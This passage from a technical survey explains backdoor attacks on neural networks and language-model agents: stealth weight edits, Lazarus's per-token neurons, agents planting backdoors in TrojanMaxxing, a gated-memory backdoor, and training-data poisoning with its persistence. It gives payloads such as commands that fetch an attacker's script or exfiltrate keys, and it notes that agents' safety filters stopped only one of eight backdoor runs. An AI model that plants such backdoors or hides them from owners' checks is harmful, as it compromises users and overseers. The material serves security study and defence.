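The theorems assume that the attacker can change the model. A stealth attack is for someone with this access who wants the system to stay in service. The owner would notice simpler attacks at once, such as deleting the model or ruining its accuracy.

This kind of stealth attack works only if the attacker can write to the model before it reaches the owner and the owner does not later restore a clean version. Smaller changes after the attack are less of a problem for the attacker. Sutton and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned their stained models, and the neurons still responded to their triggers. Tyukin and colleagues did not test the effect of storing the weights at lower precision, which is common with downloaded models.

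### The spread of the features

An attacker needs very little data to estimate R, the radius of the ball that holds the test points. Tyukin and colleagues used 1% of the training pictures for CIFAR-10 and 25 pictures for MNIST. An outsider may have none of the owner's data, but in some networks they can calculate a limit on R from the weights and the range of values a pixel can take.

A poor estimate of R makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. If R is too small, some test pictures lie outside the ball and may activate the neuron. If R is too large, the attacker has to find a trigger further from ordinary pictures than necessary, which may be difficult. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by starting in the first layer, where the neuron's inputs are pixels, whose range is known.

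### Finding the trigger

The attack works even if no picture produces the feature vector that the attacker drew at random. The attacker builds the neuron around the vector that the search found instead, so the trigger works by construction. An inaccurate search only makes it more likely that a test picture will also set off the neuron. The attacker can also confirm that the trigger works before planting the neuron.

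Later methods rely less on the search for a trigger image. Sutton and colleagues first choose the neuron's weights at random and then look for a picture that excites it as strongly as possible, so the picture doesn't have to match a particular feature vector. They prove that a random neuron is unlikely to respond strongly to ordinary inputs if the feature space has many dimensions and the data vary mainly along a few of them. Data confined to a few directions can therefore help an attacker whose trigger is free to leave them, since random weights mostly point elsewhere. In the CIFAR-10 attacks, sparse features were an obstacle because the trigger had to stay among the active entries.

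Cao and colleagues need no search. Their first neuron takes input only from the pixels under the patch, so they get the strongest response by setting each of those pixels to its highest or lowest value, depending on the sign of its weight. Because these extreme values are whole numbers, the method also avoids a weakness that Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments, which treated pixels as real numbers although image files usually store whole numbers.

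Delivery is a more serious problem, because even a well-hidden backdoor is useless if the trigger can't reach the model intact. With γ = 0.9, the neuron's response falls by half if the trigger's inner product with the weights drops by 2.5%, and to zero if it drops by 5%. (For a trigger built around a target picture, these percentages apply to the difference between the two feature vectors.) Compression, resizing or a camera could easily cause a drop that large. None of the 2021 experiments put a printed trigger in front of a camera, so they are evidence about attackers who can submit an image file, not about attackers who put a trigger on a real stop sign.

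### A fixed validation set

Unlike the owner in the theorems, real owners can keep testing with new pictures. As long as they choose the pictures without knowing the trigger, this only makes M larger, and whether that matters depends on the dimension. A 1% chance of exposure requires a minimum number of tests. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 tests a day, an owner would reach that minimum on the second day in 20 dimensions, but only after about 160,000 years in 50 dimensions.

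Testing on new pictures is also difficult in practice because the owner recorded the original system's outputs only for the old validation set. To judge the output for a new picture, the owner needs a clean copy of the model or the correct answer. With just the correct answer, the owner can detect a change only if it is large enough to alter the predicted label.

Ordinary inputs might still trigger an attack that passed validation once the model is in use. Sutton and colleagues give a formula for the upper limit on how often a neuron responds to ordinary inputs, using only a random sample of them. If none of 1,000 samples triggers the neuron, the limit is about 6%, and it falls to about 0.7% with 100,000 samples. The real rate may be far lower, but an attacker with only a small sample can't be sure that it is.

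The owner can defeat the attack only by learning the trigger. This could happen if the system logs its inputs and somebody investigates a strange decision, though by then the attacker may have what they wanted.

### Checking outputs and not weights

The results so far assume that the owner judges the model only by its outputs. Comparing the model file with a trusted copy would expose a change to even one weight, whatever trigger or γ the attacker chose. The attacker's best hope is to change the model before anyone makes the trusted copy, as an insider could.

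Without a clean copy, inspection makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. A detector that Zeng and colleagues tested on language models caught 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Attackers can also change the evidence that an inspector would look for. In one version of the method that Sutton and colleagues describe, the attacker adds the new weights to those of a working neuron, which keeps its original function. The layer then contains no silent neuron for an inspector to find, and pruning silent neurons would not remove the backdoor.

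## Editing the weights of language models and agents

An attacker who needs a trigger for an image classifier can adjust an image's pixels gradually until its feature vector is suitable. Text can't be adjusted this way because words are discrete. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Tyukin, Higham, Gorban and others, 2024) describes a way around this problem. The attacker first chooses a prompt, then finds the feature vector the model produces for it, and builds the neuron to respond to that vector.

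### One neuron for one prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. Each token's feature vector passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds to it. In most language models, every block includes a feed-forward layer with two sets of weights. Each neuron has a row in the first set, which determines what it responds to, and a column in the second, which determines what it adds to the feature vector when it responds.

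The attack rewrites one neuron's row of incoming weights and column of outgoing weights. The attacker runs the trigger prompt through the model and records the feature vector that enters the chosen layer at the last token. The attacker then overwrites the neuron with the smallest incoming weights. Its new row points in the direction of the recorded vector, as in the image attacks, with a threshold just short of that vector. For the column, the attacker uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model write the desired reply. The neuron shifts the feature vector so that the rest of the model, which is unaltered, produces the reply, and the neuron itself contains no text.

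Language models rescale feature vectors to a standard length before the feed-forward layer, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate how far the owner's data spread. Some models, including Meta's Llama, pose a different problem because their neurons have no thresholds. The group solved this by finding a direction in which nearly all feature vectors extend by the same amount, so that a weight along that direction acts as a threshold.

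The whole procedure takes a few runs of the model and no training data, and in many cases a laptop is enough.

### How often the neuron responds by accident

An attacker wants to know how many ordinary prompts will set off the neuron. The answer depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's feature vectors, which *Stealth edits to large language models* defines through pairs of prompts. Take two ordinary prompts at random, with feature vectors x and y scaled to length 1, and let q be the probability that x and y are too close together to count as separable. The intrinsic dimension is

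n = −1 − log₂ q,

so each extra dimension halves the share of inseparable pairs. What counts as "too close" depends on how strict the neuron is. In the group's experiments, the neuron responded only to feature vectors whose inner product with the trigger's was above 0.995, and two prompts counted as inseparable if their inner product was at least 0.98.

The theorem then says that a random ordinary prompt activates the neuron with a probability of at most

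2^(−(1+n)/2).

To derive this bound, suppose a share p of ordinary prompts activates the neuron. Two prompts drawn independently will both activate it with probability p². When they do, both feature vectors lie in the same small cap around the trigger, so they are close to each other and therefore inseparable. This means p² can't exceed q, so p can't exceed √q. Since q = 2^(−(1+n)), p is at most 2^(−(1+n)/2).

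For n = 19, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. For n = 39, it is 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. If a service handles a million prompts a day, the first bound allows up to 977 accidental activations and the second about one. An attacker would probably find 977 too many, but the bound is a worst case and the real number may be far lower.

An attacker can't easily verify an intrinsic dimension n as high as 39. The group estimated intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts. That sample contains about 200 million pairs, so the smallest share of inseparable pairs it could reveal is 1 in 200 million. This share corresponds to n ≈ 27 and a bound of about 1 in 14,000. Finding even one inseparable pair at n = 39 would take around 1.5 million prompts.

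A companion theorem holds for any fixed test prompt and, like the 2020 theorem, treats the trigger as random. The bound has the same form, but n is now the intrinsic dimension of the triggers, and the attacker decides how to generate them. The group generated triggers in two ways, by adding random typing errors to a chosen prompt and by putting an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia in front of it. The second method gives a valid input that is unlikely to be in a test suite.

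The experiments used two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The group planted 1,000 edits from each of two collections of factual prompts, one at a time, at various depths. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same collection activated the neuron. Early layers were worse because their intrinsic dimension is low and a vector that produces the right reply is harder to find there. Edits worked best about halfway through the model, where intrinsic dimension is highest.

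When a trigger contained typing errors, other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated the neuron. This precision helps keep the backdoor hidden, but it also means that somebody has to supply the trigger almost exactly. That is easy for an attacker who can type into the chatbot, but an attacker who needs a victim to type the trigger by chance can't rely on it happening.

### Why a model that is easy to correct is easy to attack

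The group's main purpose was repair, as with the correctors that led to the 2020 attack. Language models sometimes state falsehoods, and retraining a model to fix one known falsehood is expensive and may introduce others. A high intrinsic dimension lets an owner change the answer to one prompt and leave almost every other answer alone. An attacker can use the same algorithm to make an equally precise change, but with a different reply.

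It would therefore be hard to train a model that accepts precise repairs but resists precise attacks. Giving up the repairs wouldn't make the model much safer either. A low intrinsic dimension weakens the limit on accidental activations, but the neuron still responds to its trigger, so an attacker who can tolerate some accidents may still attack. The owner of a hard-to-edit model can still retrain it, though.

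Model editing and its misuse both predate this theorem. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and co-workers published in 2022. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, ROME locates the feed-forward weights in the middle layers through which a model recalls a fact, then applies a rank-one update to them. This changes a weight matrix W to W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, so the layer's output on an input x changes by u(v·x). That change is zero only if x is exactly perpendicular to v. *Stealth edits to large language models* objects to ROME because every edit therefore slightly changes the layer's output on almost every input. A stealth edit avoids this problem because the activation function keeps the neuron's output at or near zero until the input crosses the threshold.

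Attackers could still use ROME despite the disturbance. In 2023, the company Mithril Security used it to make GPT-J-6B repeat one chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model did as well as before on standard benchmarks. A year later, Li and co-workers treated planting backdoors as a kind of knowledge editing. Their method, BadEdit, uses a small set of poisoned examples to link a trigger to a target output. Zeng and colleagues note that methods of this kind lose exact control over the wording as the target text gets longer. This hardly matters for a false statement about geography, but a computer command with one wrong token usually fails.

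### Lazarus: one neuron for each token

Zeng and colleagues' own attack, Lazarus, controls the wording by giving each token of the payload a separate neuron. These neurons are all in the last feed-forward layer, so they affect the choice of the next token almost directly.

Neurons in current language models have three sets of weights. Two of them, the gate weights g and the "up" weights u, determine how strongly the neuron responds to a feature vector h:

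a = silu(g·h) × (u·h).

The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is similar to the ReLU but smooth. It is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. The neuron multiplies its third set of weights, the "down" weights, by a and adds the resulting vector to the model's running feature vector.

In the basic version of Lazarus, the attacker sets g and u to the same values, so that g·h and u·h are always equal. The neuron's response is about 0.005 if both products are −10 and about 100 if both are 10. The attacker chooses a direction for g and u that makes the products positive when the trigger is present and negative otherwise, and points the down weights towards the token that the neuron should produce.

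The neurons have to act in order. The first responds when the trigger is in the context and the payload hasn't started, and it makes the model output the payload's first token. The model reads that token at the next step, and the second neuron responds to the trigger and the token together. This continues until the payload is complete, so a payload of seven tokens takes about seven neurons.

The attacker overwrites dormant neurons. To find them, Zeng and colleagues take the 256 neurons that contribute least on ordinary inputs, then pick from these, one by one, the neurons whose joint removal changes the model's predictions least. They prove that one neuron per token is enough if a plane can separate the triggered contexts from the ordinary ones at the last layer. Their guarantee about ordinary behaviour is narrower than the intrinsic-dimension theorem because it covers only the ordinary inputs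 on which the separation holds, not random prompts in general.

They trained simple linear classifiers on the feature vectors to test whether such planes exist. The classifiers needed few examples to detect triggers in tool output, and more to detect triggers in the user's request. They also did better than chance on text that stopped just before the trigger, so the surrounding task provides some information about whether a trigger follows. A neuron fitted to such contexts may be responding to the kind of task as well as to the trigger.

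Weights calculated directly in this way can disrupt the model's ordinary predictions. In one test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they changed those predictions by a KL divergence of 2.8, where zero means no change. A few hundred steps of gradient descent, applied only to the edited neurons, cut this to 0.002. The following results are for the refined version, with a trigger that appears during the task.

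| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success rate | Payload without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None observed |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None observed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None observed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None observed |

The layer in the 8B model has more than 12,000 neurons, and only seven of the 23 training examples contained the trigger. The success rate was at least as high when the trigger was in the user's request. More data barely changed the success rate on this model and mostly reduced the disturbance to ordinary predictions. On Qwen3.6-27B, the disturbance was small from the start, but the attack failed about half the time until the attacker had many more examples.

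"None observed" refers to 2,169 trigger-free contexts for the 8B model, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. A rate that high would be a problem for an attacker whose victim runs an agent all day, since one stray command might reveal the backdoor.

### Why a few tokens are enough

Six or seven tokens can do little harm in a chatbot, where a person reads them, but in an agent they can be enough for a command that downloads a script of any length from the attacker's server and runs it. The model has to produce the command only once, and the rest of the attack doesn't depend on the model's weights.

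The script runs with the agent's permissions, so it can read and change whatever the agent can, including source code, passwords and access keys, and send them elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues note that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, give the agent a command line, network access and credentials by default. With these defaults, a triggered model gives the attacker roughly the access they would have if logged in remotely as the user. The danger therefore depends mainly on what the owner lets the agent do, rather than on how many neurons were edited.

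### Where Lazarus works less well

The payload has to be in the right format because each agent program recognizes commands only in its own notation. The redistributor of a checkpoint may not know which program the victim uses. Zeng and colleagues trained a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B on 15 formats and tested it with three agent programs. The training data included the formats of two of these programs, and the edit produced the complete command in 75% of cases with one but only 26% with the other. With the third program, whose format was not in the training data, it did so in 40% of cases. Whether a format was in the training data evidently doesn't fully explain these differences. More data might help, since the edit had only 36 or 37 triggered examples for each familiar format.

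The edited models also performed slightly worse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 46.6% (41 of 88 tasks) to 42.1% (37 tasks) with either kind of trigger. With one attempt per task, a gap of four tasks could easily be chance, and an owner who noticed it would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. Scores on a mathematics competition fell by zero to four percentage points with one try per problem.

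The success rates need more caution because Zeng and colleagues measured them mostly on recorded contexts. They took the text of an earlier session up to the trigger and checked whether the model predicted each token of the payload, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. In real use, a model that picks a wrong token has to continue from its own mistake. The payload in the main tests was a harmless command that prints a message. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that only tests with freely acting agents could show that the attack works from beginning to end. The results on recorded contexts are good evidence that seven neurons can store a command and output it at the right moment, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would gain control of a machine.

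Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, when it discovered that it could edit dormant neurons individually and chain them together. The researchers then spent months on the theory, the tests and the defences.

### Asking an agent to do it

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole edit. Their method builds on "weight-space programming", in which a language model reads the weights of another neural network, works out what they do and rewrites them. Takehi and colleagues had used this technique to make a small model better at mathematics. Dabholkar and colleagues used it to plant backdoors in vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text.

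Three of the five targets were content moderation models, which judge whether an image breaks a written policy. An attacker who uploads pictures to a website controls the image such a model receives but not the prompt. The payload for these three models was a verdict of "safe". The other two targets read text in images, and their payload was a fixed string in place of the right answer.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access, so it couldn't look up published attacks. It had a small set of sample images and could submit edits to a server, which tested them on images the agent couldn't see. The instructions prohibited training, gradients and automated search. The agent had to design both the trigger and the edit. The trigger could change each pixel's brightness by at most four levels, which is too little for a person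 to notice.

| Model edited | Agent | Weights changed | Cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (moderation) | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | $22.52 | 93–98% |
| LlavaGuard (moderation) | Mythos 5.2 | Safety filter stopped the run | $8.34 | – |
| QwenGuard (moderation) | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | $15.07 | At least 98% |
| QwenGuard (moderation) | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | $18.95 | At least 98% |
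| ShieldGemma 2 (moderation) | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | $9.80 | At least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 (moderation) | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | $29.12 | At least 98% |
| PaliGemma (text reading) | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | $10 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL (text reading) | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | $21 | 78–100% |

The ranges cover three benchmarks for each model. In the moderation models, the hundreds of thousands of edited weights make up between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the total. Scores on clean images changed by at most two percentage points. The completed runs on the moderation models took between 1 and 2.5 hours.

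In the moderation models that write out their verdict, the agents arrived at much the same design as Lazarus. Edited weights near the start of the vision part detect the trigger pattern. Weakly used neurons carry the signal forward, and an attention head (a component that gathers information from different positions in the input) turns it into a single number that serves as a flag. A set of neurons, one for each token, then writes the verdict. ShieldGemma 2 only has to choose between yes and no, and the two agents edited it differently. Opus 5.5 edited the last layer to favour "no". Mythos 5.2 edited the vision part so that any image with the trigger reached the rest of the model as a blank grey picture, which the unedited language part classified as safe.

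The backdoors failed most often on tall, narrow images. On scanned receipts, the Qwen2-VL backdoor worked every time when the receipt's height was less than 1.5 times its width, but only 55% of the time when the height was two to three times the width. When the backdoor failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's string and never the correct answer.

Quantization, which stores the edited weights at lower precision, was a bigger problem. Dabholkar and colleagues tested the quantized models on 50 samples. The backdoor that Opus 5.5 had built in ShieldGemma 2 survived at both 4 and 8 bits, and the one in PaliGemma still worked on 96% of triggered images at 4 bits. Most of the other edited models broke, with some calling every image safe and others producing malformed answers, although the clean models coped well with the same compression. At 4 bits, the version of QwenGuard that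 Opus 5.5 had edited lost its backdoor but still agreed with the clean model on 98% of ordinary inputs. This is an exception to Dabholkar and colleagues' conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model.

These runs show that an attacker now needs much less skill. To build the neuron of 2020 or a BadEdit backdoor, an attacker had to understand the target's architecture, decide where to edit and write the code. Here the agent did all of that for less than $30. Dabholkar and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they say that planting a backdoor now takes no more than asking an agent to do it, since they also wrote detailed instructions with a seven-step method, built the editing tools and the scoring server, and supplied a powerful graphics processor. But once someone has built such a setup, others can reuse it. The instructions presented the job as harmless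 weight editing, and the agents' safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs.

An agent doesn't give an attacker access to the victim's system or a way to deliver the trigger. The target models were also small, with at most 4.3 billion weights, and none could run commands. Lazarus shows that larger models used as agents are vulnerable to a similar edit, but in that work the researchers fitted the weights with their own optimization procedure.

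### A backdoor in the model's lookup memory

All these attacks alter the ordinary layers of a network. Some recent models also have a gated memory, a very large table of learned vectors that adds capacity without much extra computation. The model uses the last few tokens of the text to look up entries in the table, scales the result by a gate (a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context), and adds it to its running feature vector. DeepSeek's Engram is one such design. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, has a similar one with about 51 billion parameters in its table.

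In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in this memory and left the rest of the model, the "backbone", unchanged. The work comes from the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm. The attacker can change the table entries, the "fusion" weights that transform and gate them, or both. Fogel and colleagues trained the new values rather than calculating them by hand. They used pairs of inputs that differed only in the trigger, and rewarded the payload when the trigger was present and the original behaviour when it was absent.

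A gated memory suits a backdoor because a trigger phrase always leads to the same table entries, whatever text surrounds it. The attacker does not have to build a neuron that detects the trigger, as in a stealth edit. In a small test model with 14.2 million parameters, the attacker altered only 72 rows of the table and some fusion weights. The payload then appeared on 96.6% of triggered inputs and on 0.1% of the matching inputs without the trigger. Restoring the original memory values or shutting the gates cut the success rate to 0.32% or less, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory. Changing only the fusion weights still gave a success rate of 90.3%.

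Results on the full-size model were weaker. Fogel and colleagues changed only its fusion weights, 0.019% of all parameters, so that the trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the requests in one standard collection and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. They trained a separate checkpoint for each collection, so no single backdoored model achieved both results. A general change in behaviour like this is also harder to produce than a fixed string, because the model has to write a different harmful answer to each request.

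The location of the change matters more to an owner than these percentages, because an integrity check that covers only the backbone would miss the change in either model. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory is part of the ordinary checkpoint files, so comparing the complete files with a trusted copy would reveal the change. DeepSeek's design also allows a developer to distribute the memory separately, and an attacker could then replace that file without changing the checkpoint that holds the backbone.

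## Attacks planted during training

Unlike BadEngram and the weight edits before it, data poisoning doesn't require write access to the model's files, because the owner's own training run plants the backdoor.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's total error on its examples. Suppose a few stop signs in the training data have a yellow square on them and the label "speed limit". A classifier that ignores the square gets all of these wrong. Only the square separates them from ordinary stop signs, so changing the weights to make the classifier respond to it reduces the error. The change barely affects the error on the other examples, because none of them has a yellow square. Training makes this change automatically, so nobody has to work out which weights to adjust.

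Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets*. They trained 90 versions of a digit classifier, one for each way of mislabelling one digit as another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of digits with the trigger received the attacker's label. Their road-sign classifiers classified more than 90% of stop signs that had a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the classifier labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

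In one of the sign classifiers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. Training had produced roughly what Tyukin and colleagues later built by hand.

### Compared with editing the weights

An attacker needs very little access to poison training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture, the training recipe or the program that will run the finished agent, and who can only add documents to the text that the developer collects from the web.

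The poisoner has less control in return, because they have to publish the examples and wait, whereas someone who edits weights can test the edit before anyone else sees the model. A poisoner also can't expect ε = 0, because a slightly different training set changes almost every output a little. This matters little, since the owner has no recorded outputs from an unpoisoned version to compare with. A learned trigger can be broader than an edited one. Hu and colleagues used one trigger that consisted of any file path containing a certain company's name, and it worked about as well on paths missing from the poisoned documents (92.0%) as on paths that appeared in them (92.2%). The stealth edits of 2024 mostly failed to activate when the trigger was misspelled in a different way.

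Editing a model's weights and poisoning its training data leave different evidence. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot the anomalous weights left by an edit like Lazarus. Poisoning changes the weights through ordinary training, so there may be no anomalous weights to find. Comparing the file with a trusted copy doesn't help either, because the trusted copy also has the backdoor. But the poisoned examples stay in the training data, and an owner who has kept that data can search it for them.

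### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack still worked when only 10% of the training images had the trigger. Nobody could supply 10% of a language model's training text. Researchers used to assume that an attack needed a fixed percentage of the training data, so they expected poisoning to get harder as models grew and trained on more text.

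Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

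The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Gibberish is about the easiest payload, though, and 250 documents may not be enough for a more useful one. Hu and colleagues chose a payload that an attacker would want, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. When the trigger was a rare string of characters and 0.1% of the training text was poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), one 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. With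 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results at the lowest poisoning rates are noisy, but 2,500 documents were clearly far less effective.

An attacker could perhaps poison even half a million documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and co-workers that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training corpus.

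In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the form of the documents greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. Some documents demonstrated the attack as a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 3.2% of the time when the documents were demonstrations and 92.7% of the time when they were plain statements. This is bad for defenders, because a filter can search for conversations in suspicious places but has little to flag in an ordinary technical note.

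### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean data makes a poison stronger. One would expect clean data to dilute the poison or, at worst, leave it as strong as before.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. It never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced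 German at most 4.0% of the time.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Payload with trigger, poison only | Payload with trigger, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits misread as 7, small image classifier | 500 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both the name Michael and a list of numbers, so the model could link German to either. Linking it to the number lists takes a smaller change in the weights, and the result never shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule out this link because they appear without German, so the model can only link German to the name.

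Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The share of the trait that shows up when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76%. The closeness to the measured 72.0% is no evidence for the formula, since Clarke and colleagues picked the constants for illustration. The formula also fails to explain why a large enough dose of poison sometimes works without clean data,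 as it did on the small model Gemma-3-4b-it.

The effect occurs only if the clean data resembles the poison but lacks the trigger. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. The language models were small, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. Even so, it undermines the common-sense precaution of training a small model on a suspect batch of data alone. The owner might find nothing wrong and add the batch to similar data from trusted sources, which would complete the backdoor. Screening the content of the examples isn't reliable either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data that passed safety screening could still make a model misaligned.

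### Whether later training removes the backdoor

If later training on clean data removed backdoors, poisoning would matter much less.

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and co-workers at Anthropic in 2024, is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove backdoors. They trained backdoors into language models, including one that inserted security flaws into code, and then applied standard safety training. Some of the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize the trigger better, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). But Hubinger and co-workers controlled the fine-tuning, so they didn't establish whether a backdoor could last as long if an outsider planted it by poisoning the pretraining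 data.

A backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and three of their four attacks were still measurable after the models had been trained as chatbots. Hu and colleagues extended this to agents. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the attack with the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training (in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers) and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The smaller models ended at 51.9% and 13.1%. Before fine-tuning, the rate was low at every size because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would work. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have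 found little, because the backdoor became effective only after clean fine-tuning.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 tries produced the command. An average success rate of about 8% per try could produce a score of 92.7%. But an attacker also gets many tries if an agent encounters the trigger every day.

A developer can also inherit a backdoor by starting from someone else's model. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, warn that attackers can use poisoned checkpoints as well as poisoned datasets to make a coding agent run their commands. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how further training affects a poisoned checkpoint. Their trigger was a code comment,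 and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor initially succeeded 100% of the time on all three models. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of programming work and trained it on further tasks with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor: after fine-tuning | Refined backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
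|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

These rates are for a single try, so if an attacker can retry, the 8% left in the 30B model and the 92.7% reported by Hu and colleagues could reflect equally reliable backdoors.

The backdoor weakened mostly during fine-tuning and only slightly more during reinforcement learning. Neither stage contained the trigger, so the developer could weaken the backdoor only as a side effect. Zhan and colleagues analyse this with a first-order approximation. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean training error and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's own error, which is low when the backdoor works well. One clean training step of size η changes the backdoor's error by about −η(g_c·g_b). The step therefore weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions and strengthens it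 if they roughly agree. A backdoor is more likely to last if it starts with a very low error and its gradient doesn't conflict with the clean one. The refined backdoors in the table come from an extra round of training with these two aims, which required clean examples of the same kind of work but not the developer's own data.

The original 30B model solved 33.7% of the problems on a standard programming benchmark, while the versions with a backdoor solved 6.7% and 5.3% at the time of release. Any developer who ran the benchmark would have rejected them, so these were not stealth attacks in any useful sense. The original 3B and 7B models solved almost none of the problems, so their scores could not fall much.

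Clean training sometimes disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training deactivated them in models of three sizes. The preference data came from the same public collection that Hu and colleagues used, but their backdoor survived, probably because it affected a different behaviour. The collection teaches models to prefer harmless answers, which directly opposes a backdoor for harmful ones. It has little to do with what an agent types into a command line, which is what Hu and colleagues' backdoor affected. Clean training seems to remove a backdoor when it happens to cover the behaviour that the backdoor affects, but the model's owner doesn't know which behaviour that is.

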